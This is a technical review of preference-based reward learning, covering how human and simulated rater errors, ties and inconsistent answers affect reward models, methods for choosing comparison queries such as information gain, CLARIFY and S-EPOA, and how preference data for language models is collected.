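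For each task, they paused training ten times, once every 20,000 steps, to collect feedback. Each time, they selected 200 pairs of clips and had 50 people judge each pair by choosing the first clip, the second clip, "equal" or "can't tell". The majority answer became the label. The researchers dropped any pair that most people couldn't judge, never more than 27 of the 200, and trained the reward model on 100 of the rest. For comparison, they trained other agents with an error-free simulated rater like the one from 2017.

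In the first round, the crowd's label matched the simulated rater's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. All three tasks used the same clips, because the agent had not yet received any feedback. Only the task description and the benchmark reward differed, so the gap between 75% and 58% comes from what the researchers asked people to judge.

Random errors by individuals can explain little of the mismatch. If each of 50 people has a 60% chance of picking the better of two clips, the majority will pick it about 92% of the time. At 70%, the majority is almost never wrong. Ties explain some of the rest. The simulated rater never answered "equal" in this round, but the crowd did for some pairs, and each of those counts as a mismatch. If a quarter of the crowd's labels for running had been ties, the crowd would have agreed with the benchmark on 77% of the pairs where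 it chose a winner, compared with 58% of all pairs.

The next table compares the trained agents. A score of 1 means an agent did as well as one trained directly on the benchmark reward at the same stage. Each score is an average of ten runs.

| Stage of training | Stand (human / simulated) | Walk (human / simulated) | Run (human / simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortly after the first round | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
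| Up to the last round (190,000 steps) | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| After the last round | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

Agents trained on human answers did better at first than those trained by the simulated rater, but they had no advantage when results were averaged over all ten rounds. After the last round, the agents trained by the simulated rater did better on every task, by a very large margin on standing.

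Over the same period, agreement between raters rose, from a kappa of about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. This probably happened because a half-trained agent often produces one clip that is clearly better than the other, whereas an untrained one flails in both. Metcalf and colleagues read the higher agreement as a sign that the task became easier for raters, but they also conclude from the agents' scores that people struggle to guide an agent that is already close to the target. Both could be true if most pairs became easier to judge while the few that showed how to turn good behaviour into excellent behaviour became harder. The crowd may also have settled on its own standard. For example, one agent that learned to walk from human answers was actually running, with both feet leaving the ground.

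Using the first round of answers, the researchers tried training only on the pairs with the most agreement. This should help if agreement is a good guide to quality.

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Random pairs did better than high-agreement pairs for standing and walking, and the difference for running was within the variation between training runs. Pairs with the least agreement did worst throughout. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the top 100 and bottom 100 shared 27 pairs, and the difference between the two sets would probably be larger with more data. High-agreement pairs may have failed to help because they are the obvious ones. From them the reward model learns that standing beats lying down, which it would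 soon have learned anyway, but not the finer distinctions.

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early advantage of human labels to weak preferences and ties, which the simulated rater never gave. That is plausible, but they didn't isolate the effect of ties. The human and simulated labels also differed in which clip won, and either difference could have produced the better start. A direct test would keep the winners the crowd chose and replace only its ties with the benchmark's choices. If the advantage disappeared, that would show the ties had caused it.

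The design also does not show how consistent each person was, because nobody judged the same pair twice. A low kappa could therefore mean that individuals answered erratically or that each was consistent but disagreed with the others.

### When most answers contradict the benchmark

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, report a much worse match between human answers and the benchmark reward. For a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen, 60% of the answers contradicted the reward in one set of recordings and 55% did in another. The researchers describe the labels as exceptionally noisy.

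Random error can't easily explain a disagreement rate above 50%. Raters who guess every time will contradict the benchmark half the time, and raters who make occasional mistakes, or err only on close pairs, will do so less often. Any mix of these raters will therefore disagree with it at most 50% of the time, apart from chance. To reach 60%, raters must reliably prefer the clip with the lower reward in some kinds of pair. Those pairs would make up 20% of the data if raters guessed on all the others, or 56% if they got 90% of the others right.

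If 60% of answers contradicted the benchmark, a designer who trusted the benchmark could reverse every answer and make 60% of them right. Reversing guesses would still leave about half of them wrong. A contradiction rate well above half therefore suggests that raters were judging by a different standard from the benchmark's, although a simple error, such as swapping the two clips when saving the answers, could have the same effect.

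The strength of this evidence depends on the number of answers and how ties were counted. With 100 answers, pure guessing would produce 60 or more contradictions about 3% of the time, and 55 or more about 18% of the time. If 30% of the answers were ties and each was counted as a contradiction, raters who contradicted the benchmark in 43% of their decisive answers would reach 60% overall. So the case for a systematic difference is fairly good for the first set of recordings and weak for the second.

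Agents trained on these answers still scored 70.2 and 89.0 with the method that Yang and colleagues propose and 76.3 and 75.1 with an older one, but only 4.5 and 14.4 with a third. The higher scores don't necessarily mean that the answers contained more useful information than the contradiction rate suggests, because the agents learned from fixed recordings. Agents that learn this way can do well even with a wrong reward, because they stay close to the recorded behaviour. Researchers call this the survival instinct, and Yang and colleagues ran most of their tests on other tasks to avoid it.

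They also flipped simulated answers at random for a four-legged robot, and every preference-based method got worse as the flip rate approached 50%. This shows the effect of random errors, but the human errors may not have been random. It would be more informative to examine what the winners in the contradicted pairs have in common. If raters kept choosing the hand that moved more smoothly, for example, the designer would have found a preference that the benchmark leaves out.

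### What errors cost in training

To find out which errors do the most damage, researchers add them to simulated answers one at a time. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a simulated rater for this purpose. It answers each query in four steps:

1. If both clips have a partial return below a set level, it declines to answer, and the system discards the pair.
2. If the two partial returns differ by less than a threshold, it answers "equal".
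3. Otherwise it chooses a clip by the Bradley-Terry formula, with a setting $\beta$ that controls how reliably it picks the better one.
4. It then reverses its choice with probability $\epsilon$.

Switching on one flaw at a time gives the following raters.

| Rater | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher reward |
| Stoc | Errs more often on close pairs ($\beta = 1$) |
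| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its answers ($\epsilon = 0.1$) |
| Skip | Declines to judge two poor clips |
| Equal | Calls close pairs equal |
| Myopic | Gives each step 10% less weight than the next |

The simulated rater Myopic has a systematic bias toward the end of a clip. In a 50-step clip, the last 7 steps get more than half of the total weight, so a robot that runs well and then stumbles loses to one that stumbles first and then runs well. Mistake, which imitates slips, reverses 10% of its answers, producing twice as many errors as the 2017 assumption that 10% of answers are random. All the simulated raters use the same reward function, so none of them imitates disagreement between people or a lasting cycle, such as consistently preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

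Lee and colleagues tested two training methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. Label smoothing, a standard remedy that trains the model towards slightly less certain labels, didn't help.

On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, agents learned better from Equal and Skip than from Oracle. A rater that makes no mistakes can give less useful feedback because it picks a winner however small the difference. If clip A is better by a hundredth of a point, Oracle chooses it every time, and the reward model gets the same label as it would for a difference of 10 points. Training then pushes the two clips' predicted scores apart in both cases. Equal keeps the scores of close clips together, and Skip leaves out comparisons between two failures. This fits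 the explanation that Metcalf and colleagues gave for the early advantage of human feedback in their results, although a program that answers "equal" only when the rewards are close is much more consistent than a crowd of human raters.

Later work has studied errors that follow a pattern. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, reversed between 10% and 40% of a simulated rater's answers, either at random or according to features of the clips. They trained agents with RIME, a 2024 method that treats answers as probably wrong when they conflict with the reward model's predictions. The table gives average returns over five runs, out of a possible 1,000.

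| Which answers are wrong | Walker (10% / 40% wrong) | Cheetah (10% / 40% wrong) | Quadruped (10% / 40% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 848 / 120 | 652 / 309 | 575 / 102 |
| Those about similar clips | 777 / 360 | 585 / 270 | 443 / 89 |
| Those about clips the reward model scores alike | 918 / 113 | 550 / 2 | 460 / 120 |
| A mix of the last two patterns | 762 / 170 | 562 / 0 | 326 / 91 |

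The paper tested eight error patterns on each of the three robots. With 10% of answers wrong, the agent did worse than with random errors in 20 of the 24 cases. With 20% wrong, it did worse in only 11, and at the two higher rates in 18 and 16. Results varied a lot between runs. The quadruped's score of 575, for example, had a standard deviation of 270. Many of the individual differences could therefore be due to chance, though the cheetah's drop from 309 to almost nothing is too large to dismiss.

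Errors about similar clips often do little harm because the clips should get similar rewards anyway. If the rater reverses a pair that differs by a tenth of a point, the reward model ends up only slightly wrong about the two clips. Reversed answers do more harm when the reward model scores two clips alike, because their true values may be far apart and the model may not have learned the difference yet. RIME can't detect these errors, because they don't contradict a confident prediction.

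People probably make many errors that do little harm to training, since they struggle to compare clips that look alike. Li and colleagues saw this pattern in language models that judged images. In a task where a cart has to balance a pole, a small model gave the wrong answer 45.8% of the time, mostly about similar images. The agent trained on its answers still learned, with a return of −201, while random errors at the same rate led to −2,237. Two larger models had error rates of only 7.0% and 0.8%, but agents did better with random errors than with these models' errors, though each test used only one run.

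RIME had mixed results against three methods that don't try to find wrong answers. It came first in 6% of the cheetah tests, 37% of the walker tests and 44% of the quadruped tests. If all four methods were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time, so RIME did worse than average on the cheetah and somewhat better than average on the other two. A designer therefore can't rely on software to correct wrong answers afterwards.

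With enough data, even very frequent errors can be tolerable if they are random and fall mostly on close pairs. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a large reward model to generate up to 300,000 comparisons of text answers. In one version, each winner was drawn at random with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The best achievable improvement still grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, though the curve fitted a little less closely. The agents in the robot experiments had a few thousand labels at most, and random reversals hit easy pairs as often as close ones. At a similar error rate of 30%, the walker's return was less than half its return at 10%.

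### Fitting scores to inconsistent answers

Collecting more answers gives a more precise estimate of how often raters choose A over B, but there may be no set of scores that reproduces those frequencies. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyzes what a Bradley-Terry model learns in that case.

The formula fits perfectly only if each item has a positive number $h$ such that the odds of choosing A over B equal $h(A)/h(B)$. The reward is then the logarithm of $h$. It follows that the odds around any triangle must multiply to 1:

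$$\frac{h(A)}{h(B)} \cdot \frac{h(B)}{h(C)} \cdot \frac{h(C)}{h(A)} = 1$$

A designer with many answers about the same three clips can check this condition directly. If raters choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time, the product of the odds is $(7/3)^3$, or about 12.7, rather than 1. The condition can also fail without a cycle. If raters choose A over B, B over C and A over C, each 70% of the time, the order is clear, but the product is about 2.3 because the formula predicts that they would choose A over C 84% of the time.

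When no Bradley-Terry model fits the data perfectly, the fitting procedure finds the closest one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this is the model with the smallest average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of error in predicted probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. So when raters answer inconsistently, what the reward model learns depends on which queries the designer asked.

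In the 70% cycle, if all three pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting reward model gives the three clips equal scores. If the pair of C and A appears only a tenth as often as the other two, the best fit puts A above B and B above C, with a gap of about 0.63 each time. It then predicts that raters will choose A over C 78% of the time, but they choose C 70% of the time. There are too few answers about that pair to outweigh the rest. If A and B were the rarely compared pair instead, the same opinions would produce a different ranking.

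Disagreement between raters causes a similar problem. Suppose 60% of raters strongly prefer a fast car to a careful one, with a reward gap of 3, and the other 40% prefer the careful car just as strongly. About 59% of all answers will favour the fast car, and the gap fitted to those answers will be 0.37. The reward model then represents a mild preference for speed that no rater has.

Even when the formula is right, a model learns faster from some sets of queries than from others. Pukdee and colleagues identify two factors that matter: the margin (how far apart the compared items are) and how well the comparisons connect the items. If raters compare hops only with hops and falls only with falls, their answers can't show how much better a hop is than a fall. A neural network may estimate the difference from what the clips have in common, but a few comparisons between hops and falls would show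 it directly.

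## Choosing pairs that raters can tell apart

A training run produces far more clips than anyone can compare, so the system usually chooses which pairs to show. People may not be able to answer if it simply picks the pairs whose answers it can least predict. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. The owner's ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1 would halve that range if they answered correctly, but hardly anyone could see the difference.

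An easier question can sometimes split the range at the same point. Suppose the owner dislikes a speed in proportion to its distance from their ideal, whether it is too fast or too slow. They will then prefer 2 metres per second to 8 if their ideal is below 5, and 8 if it is above 5. Most people could tell those two speeds apart at a glance. A good selection rule should therefore favour 2 and 8 over 4.9 and 5.1, but two popular rules don't reliably do so.

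### Disagreement among reward models

In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on the same answers. Each model predicted the probability that the rater would choose clip A from each candidate pair. The system then showed raters the pairs on which these predictions varied most, a method called disagreement sampling. If three models predict 10%, 50% and 90%, the rater's choice will contradict at least one of them. If all three predict 50%, the variance is zero, so the system chooses other pairs.

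A similar rule picks pairs whose average prediction is closest to 50%, so it treats those two cases alike. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rule puts a large burden on raters. When every model predicts 50%, the models may have already learned that people are split on the pair, with nothing more to learn about it.

Disagreement sampling also tends to pick close pairs, though less directly. *S-EPOA* shows this with an approximate proof that assumes the models' errors are equally large for every clip. It happens because the logistic curve is steepest where the gap between two clips is zero. Suppose two reward models misjudge the gap by 1 point in opposite directions. If the true gap is 0, they predict 27% and 73%. If it is 4, they predict 95% and 99%. The errors are the same size, but the predictions differ much more for the close pair. In practice, reward models also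 make larger errors on unfamiliar behaviour, so disagreement sampling picks some novel pairs as well as close ones.

Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Those tests used a simulated rater that never made mistakes, so the result can't be due to raters failing to tell the clips apart. The reward models may have disagreed most about odd behaviour that the agent would soon abandon, or many of the chosen pairs may have been nearly identical to one another. *DUO* addresses both problems by favouring clips that the current policy is likely to produce, then grouping similar queries and showing the rater only one from each group.

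*LEMUR* (2026) compared random pairs with the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed. The uncertain pairs did modestly better, but how much behaviour each query covered mattered more.

### Volume removal

When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a robot can assign probabilities to many candidate sets of weights and update those probabilities after every answer. The volume removal rule picks the query whose answer should eliminate the most probability from the candidates.

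Let $p(w)$ be the probability that a rater with weights $w$ chooses clip A, and let $\bar p$ be its average over the candidates. If the rater chooses A, the robot multiplies the probability of each candidate by $p(w)$. The total falls from 1 to $\bar p$, so the answer removes $1-\bar p$. If the rater chooses B, the answer removes $\bar p$. Since the robot expects A with probability $\bar p$ and B with probability $1-\bar p$, the expected removal is

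$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) + (1-\bar p)\,\bar p = 2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)$$

This is at most 0.5, which it reaches when $\bar p = 0.5$. If the robot shows the same clip twice, the rater has a 50% chance of choosing each copy, whatever their weights are, so $p(w) = 0.5$ for every candidate and $\bar p = 0.5$. This query therefore gets the highest possible score, even though the robot learns nothing from the answer.

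The rule goes wrong because it measures the total probability before the robot rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With identical clips, every candidate loses half its probability, and rescaling returns each one to its original value.

Earlier researchers had nevertheless found that volume removal worked well. Bıyık and colleagues explain that this is because the optimization is difficult. The search often stops at a query that scores higher than similar ones, before it finds the highest-scoring query, which is useless. The query where it stops may be informative.

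### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues propose choosing the query with the highest information gain instead, which is the average amount by which the answer reduces uncertainty about the weights. They show that it can be written as

$$\text{information gain} = h(\bar p) - \text{average of } h(p(w))$$

where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit for a 50–50 choice and 0 for a certain one. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the rater will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the rater's weights exactly, and so measures how hard the rater finds the choice.

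With identical clips, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is 0. With an ideal pair, half the candidates predict with certainty that the rater will choose A, and the other half predict B with certainty. The robot can't predict the answer, but the rater has no doubt, so the gain is 1 bit. An obvious pair, such as a hop and a fall when every candidate favours the hop, also has a gain of 0 because the robot can already predict the answer.

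The table includes the two pairs of speeds. We assume that each metre per second away from the owner's ideal lowers the reward by 1 point, and that the owner chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Pair | Expected volume removed | Robot's uncertainty | Rater's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same clip twice | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 4.9 and 5.1 m/s | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.993 bits | 0.007 bits |
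| 2 and 8 m/s | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.24 bits | 0.76 bits |
| Ideal pair | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Volume removal gives all four pairs the same score. By the information gain measure, an answer comparing 2 and 8 provides about a hundred times as much information as one comparing 4.9 and 5.1.

However, information gain relies on a realistic model of the rater. If the robot assumed that each metre per second took away 30 points, it would predict that the owner could easily distinguish 4.9 from 5.1. The two pairs of speeds would then score 0.97 and 0.99 bits, leaving almost no reason to prefer the easy one. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest learning the model for each user.

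The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking. A designer sets a minimum information gain for each query, for example based on how much of the rater's time it takes, and the robot stops when no query meets its minimum. Stopping then is optimal because, on average, a query never becomes more informative after the robot has asked others. Suppose the robot has narrowed the owner's ideal speed to between 4.5 and 5.5. The comparison of 2 and 8 would now provide only about 0.06 bits, because an owner with any ideal speed in that range would find the two about equally good. If the minimum is 0.1 bits, the robot shouldn't ask for that comparison.

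Researchers still use information gain. For example, Merker and colleagues used it in 2026 to choose the pairs of robot movements in their experiments.

### The 2019 user studies

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the two rules in simulation, where information gain led to faster learning on all four tasks. The simulated raters also made fewer mistakes with information gain than with volume removal, especially early on. But they made only slightly fewer than with random pairs, so the main result is that volume removal produces unusually hard questions.

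The researchers then recruited 15 people for simulated driving and object-tossing tasks, and 12 for a task with a real robot arm. Participants ranked the features of the behaviour by importance, to help them answer consistently. Each then answered 30 queries per task, 15 chosen by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen which query.

After each query, participants rated from 1 to 7 how easy it was to choose. They found the information-gain queries significantly easier on all three tasks. They also said whether they could tell the two options apart. Volume removal produced several pairs they couldn't distinguish, while information gain largely avoided them. This difference was significant for driving and tossing but not for the robot arm.

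At the end of the two simulated tasks, participants compared the behaviour learned from each set of answers and significantly preferred the one learned through information gain. The researchers skipped this step for the robot arm because computing the best movement would have taken too long.

These studies show that information gain is better than volume removal for people as well as for programs. No participant saw random pairs, so the studies don't show whether information gain is better than those too. Each reward had only a few known features, so the robot could calculate the rater's uncertainty fairly well. That is much harder with a neural network reward model, because designers can usually only estimate the model's uncertainty by comparing several networks.

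### What a tie option changes

Participants in those studies had to choose one of the two movements. In the simulations, adding an "About Equal" answer improved volume removal, because showing the same clip twice no longer gives the highest score. With three possible answers, the score is highest when the robot's model gives each answer a one-in-three probability, and identical clips make "About Equal" more likely than that.

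This only partly fixes the problem. The next table uses the earlier tie formula with a threshold of 1. In the last two rows, half the candidate rewards favour one clip by the stated lead, and the other half favour the other clip by the same lead.

| Pair | Volume removed, forced choice | Volume removed, with "About Equal" | Information gain, with "About Equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same clip twice | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0 bits |
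| Lead of 1.3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.28 bits |
| Very large lead | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit |

Volume removal now selects pairs with a modest difference, which the rater will call "About Equal" a third of the time. But it still ranks two copies of the same clip above a pair that would settle the question. This agrees with the simulations, in which learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal, whether or not raters could answer "About Equal".

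### Asking which pair is easier to compare

A designer can ask the rater which pairs are easier to tell apart instead of predicting it. In *Comparing Comparisons* (2025, originally a 2024 workshop paper), Feng, Jiang and colleagues do this with a "distinguishability query", which shows the rater two pairs of clips at once. The rater says which pair is easier to tell apart, then picks the better clip in that pair only.

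The first answer is useful in itself because it indicates how strong the preferences are. Suppose one pair shows a robot falling and a robot walking, and the other shows it walking and running. If the rater finds the falling-walking pair easier to compare, the reward model can learn that the gap between falling and walking is larger than the one between walking and running. Ordinary comparisons, if error-free, would give only the order. The size of the gaps matters when the agent has to decide whether to take a risk. If running succeeds half the time and otherwise ends in a fall, this rater would want the robot to walk.

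*Comparing Comparisons* reports that agents learned faster with its method than with previous ones, and that the queries were easier for people to answer. The method was especially helpful in classical control problems, where the strength of preferences matters most. However, the rater has to watch four clips to give two answers.

The method also assumes that clips are easier to compare when they differ more in value. In the arm-scratching task, a robot that presses dangerously hard can look just like one that doesn't. The rater would call that pair difficult to compare, and the reward model would learn that the difference in value is small.

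### Comparing different skills

*S-EPOA* tries to make clips easier to tell apart by having the agent learn a variety of behaviours before raters answer any queries. During this practice, the agent has no task and earns reward for making different skills lead to recognizably different behaviour. A skill is a number or set of numbers that determines which behaviour the agent produces. For instance, one skill might make a four-legged robot crawl and another make it roll over.

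The system then draws candidate pairs in which the two clips come from different skills. It estimates the total reward that each skill earns under the current reward model and scores the pair by

$$(1 + \text{difference between the skills}) \times (1 + \text{disagreement among reward models})$$

with both quantities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with maximum disagreement but no difference between the skills scores 2. A pair with a difference of 0.8 and a disagreement of 0.5 scores 2.7, so the rater sees that one first.

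Mu and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater that guesses when two complete runs are close in total reward. In the test below, two runs counted as close if their totals differed by no more than 30% of the agent's recent average.

| Task | Pairs the rater could tell apart, disagreement sampling | Pairs the rater could tell apart, *S-EPOA* |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 33% | 48% |
| Walker, running | 24% | 46% |
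| Quadruped, walking | 36% | 38% |
| Quadruped, running | 25% | 29% |

The improvement was large for two robots with simple bodies but small for the quadruped. Agents trained with *S-EPOA* still outperformed those trained with four other methods on most tasks. The researchers also judged some of the pairs themselves, and their answers matched the benchmark reward more often for pairs chosen by *S-EPOA* than for those chosen by three of the other methods.

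But better queries explain only part of the lead. *S-EPOA*'s agents practised their skills for 500,000 to 1 million steps, while the standard method that most of the others built on used 9,000. Adding the long practice to disagreement sampling improved it a lot on the quadruped running task, and choosing pairs by skill improved it further. *S-EPOA* also learned faster on that task with a simulated rater that never guessed, so some of its advantage comes from the variety of behaviour rather than from avoiding rater mistakes.

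### Learning from the pairs that raters skip

*S-EPOA* needs an agent that can practise. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead takes all its clips from a fixed set of recordings, and it learns from the pairs that raters have already skipped.

A neural network turns each clip into a point in an abstract space. Training moves two points apart if the rater could choose between the clips, and closer together if the rater skipped the pair. This rule doesn't use which clip the rater preferred, so the researchers added a second one. It takes two answered queries at a time and places the two preferred clips near each other, and likewise the two rejected clips. A hundred answered queries give 4,950 such combinations, which helps when answers are scarce.

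The system then samples more pairs from the distances between points at which raters often gave clear answers. From this sample, it picks the pairs on which the reward models disagree most.

The main tests used a simulated rater that skipped close pairs. Across nine tasks and two definitions of "close", *CLARIFY* had the best average result in 17 of 18 comparisons with five other methods, although some leads were within the variation between runs. On four tasks where the researchers counted skips, the rater could answer 47–76% of *CLARIFY*'s queries, compared with 13–32% for a method that chooses pairs by disagreement alone.

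These tests make skipped pairs look especially costly, because the system discarded them when fitting the reward model instead of storing them as ties.

The researchers also compared *CLARIFY* with disagreement sampling, acting as the human raters themselves. They judged 1.5-second clips of a two-legged walker and could skip unclear pairs. Each method had three runs of 100 queries.

| | *CLARIFY* | Disagreement sampling |
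|---|---|---|
| Queries answered | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the benchmark | 87% | 67% |
| Agent's average return | 421 | 266 |

Out of 100 queries, *CLARIFY* therefore produced about 55 answers that matched the benchmark and 8 that contradicted it, while disagreement sampling produced about 36 and 18. Most of the benefit came from better answers rather than fewer skips. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about how the method would work with contractors, because there were only three runs and the raters were experts who had designed the method. Both agents' returns also remained far below the 830 that an agent trained on the true reward achieved.

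Two other systems learn to predict whether a rater will be able to answer. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) trains a new walking policy from scratch each time the reward model changes, because policies that develop from one another tend to behave alike. Raters then compare clips from different policies. The agent also earns reward for behavior that raters should be able to tell apart from that of earlier policies. This reward has a weight of 0.6, against 0.4 for the learned preferences, so the robot may not walk exactly as the rater wants. *DAPPER* needed fewer queries than earlier methods and was the only one that still learned consistently as the pairs became harder to judge.

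*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a query's information gain by the predicted chance of getting an answer. A query worth 0.8 bits with a 20% chance of an answer scores 0.16, and one worth 0.4 bits with a 90% chance scores 0.36. AI models that judge images took the place of human raters. Agents trained this way succeeded about 88% of the time on six robot-arm tasks, compared with 65% for the best alternative, although they also had an automatically written reward early in training.

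### The close pairs that a good agent needs

One objection to all these methods is that a good agent produces mostly good clips. Improving a robot that already hops well requires a reward model that can rank one good hop above another, but a system that avoids close pairs will rarely show raters two good hops.

Some of the evidence supports this objection. Mu, Hu and colleagues tried a version of *CLARIFY* that picked only the pairs most likely to be clear. Success fell from 78% to 61% on a task with a dial and from 68% to 49% on a task of sweeping an object into a hole. They suggest that the chosen pairs were too similar to give the reward model enough variety. Metcalf and colleagues found that agents trained on the pairs with the highest agreement between raters did no better than agents trained on random pairs, and often did worse.

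A clear answer also isn't necessarily a useful one. In the *CLARIFY* tests, disagreement sampling got fewer clear answers than a simple baseline on all four tasks where the researchers counted them, but trained better agents on each. (The paper gives much higher scores for the baseline in another place, so this comparison may not be reliable.)

But asking about a close pair doesn't help much if the rater can only guess. The reward model may also learn about small differences from large ones. In the plate example, the robot can learn whether the owner's ideal is above or below 5 metres per second by asking the owner to compare 2 with 8, without asking them to judge two similar speeds.

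That works only if the robot correctly models how preferences change with speed. Suppose the owner's ideal is 5.5, and they dislike excess speed twice as much as slowness. A speed of 2 is 3.5 too slow and loses 3.5 points, while 8 is 2.5 too fast and loses 5. The owner chooses 2, and a robot that assumes equal dislike in both directions wrongly concludes that the ideal is probably below 5. If the owner could tell 4.9 from 5.1, they would choose 5.1, which correctly suggests an ideal above 5, but they can't see the difference. A comparison of 4 and 6 avoids both problems, because the owner prefers 6 and can probably see the difference.

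This suggests starting with large differences and reducing them as the reward model improves, but stopping before raters have to guess. A designer can also reserve some queries for clips from the current policy, even when they are close, because, according to *DUO*, training depends on the reward model's accuracy in the situations that policy reaches. If raters can't see any difference in those pairs even in slow motion, further improvement may not matter to them, unless the video hides something important.

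It is a more serious problem when raters skip a pair because each clip is better in a different way, as with the fast car and the careful one. Kadokawa and colleagues recognize that people can struggle to state a preference even when the clips look different. Yet a system that learns to avoid skipped pairs will treat this pair like two identical hops and stop showing it to raters. The reward model then gets little direct evidence about how to trade speed against safety. To make the system avoid only pairs that look alike, a designer needs to know why raters skipped each pair.

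## Comparing the outputs of language models

Developers of chatbots use the same kind of preference query as the robot experiments, with texts in place of clips. The rater reads a prompt and two answers, then says which answer is better. Both answers share a prompt, so raters don't have the problem of clips that start in different situations. But a text takes much longer to judge than a clip, and the rater may not know whether what the text says is true.

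### Reading time, criteria and facts

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons that Nvidia collected to train reward models. The conversation preceding each pair of responses averaged 2,638 characters and each response averaged 1,695, so a rater had about 1,000 words to read per comparison. That takes 4 minutes at 250 words a minute, whereas raters in 2017 needed 3 to 5 seconds to compare a pair of clips. One person would need about 330 hours to make 5,000 comparisons of this length, compared with about 6 hours for the same number of clip comparisons.

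Professional work takes even longer to compare. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts from 44 occupations compare reports, spreadsheets and other work products made by AI models and by people. Each comparison took over an hour on average. They collected nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, so evaluating each model took about a year of one person's full-time work.

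Some raters save time by not reading the answers. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a website where conference visitors and others compared answers from two anonymous models. The organisers counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. This check and their other filters removed 394 of 1,685 votes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) calls human annotation of very long texts mostly impractical because reading them is so tedious, and describes how Meta largely used machine-generated examples instead.

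A text also has to satisfy several criteria. An answer that explains how to make a bomb may be very helpful and very unsafe. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta therefore collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety, with different instructions, and trained a reward model for each. When raters judged one answer significantly more helpful than the other, the helpfulness model predicted their choice 80.7% of the time and the safety model only 64.6%. If Meta had asked only which answer was better, each rater would have weighed helpfulness against safety in their own way.

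If a designer wants one overall verdict, the instructions should cover how to compare answers with different strengths. *WorkFactory* (2026) tells an AI judge not to call a tie merely because each piece of work is better in some way. The judge may call a tie if the two are equivalent overall or if the evidence can't support a preference. The judge must therefore weigh conflicting strengths, but a tie can still mean either "equal" or "can't tell". Human raters could follow the same rule, though nobody seems to have tested whether it makes them more consistent.

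Facts are harder to deal with than criteria, because a confident answer with an invented date looks as good as a correct one to a rater who doesn't know the date. Wang and colleagues' raters could search the internet but not consult a language model, and they had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. Those who judged science questions also needed a relevant degree. These precautions are sensible, but the paper doesn't measure how many errors they prevented.

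A rater's first answer may depend partly on what they happened to notice. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed raters the verdict of GPT-4, then a leading language model, whenever it differed from their own. Raters found the verdict reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. They may have noticed something they had missed, or they may just have deferred to the model.

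### From a forced choice to a graded scale

The raters for *Llama 2* first had to choose an answer, then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Raters could use the last level to indicate that they had no real preference, but only after choosing an answer.

Meta tested how well its reward models could predict choices at each level.

| Strength of preference | Safety model on safety pairs | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs |
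|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

A coin flip would score 50%, so the models had learned almost nothing that predicted the choices at the lowest level. Many of those choices were probably guesses, but raters may also have had faint preferences of their own that a model trained on everyone's answers couldn't detect.

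A year later, Meta renamed the lowest level "marginally better". According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta trained on pairs that raters had marked "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs with similar answers, although raters still had to choose a winner in them. Those choices were still useful when raters went on to improve the answer they had chosen, because the improved answer and the original formed a new pair with a clear winner.

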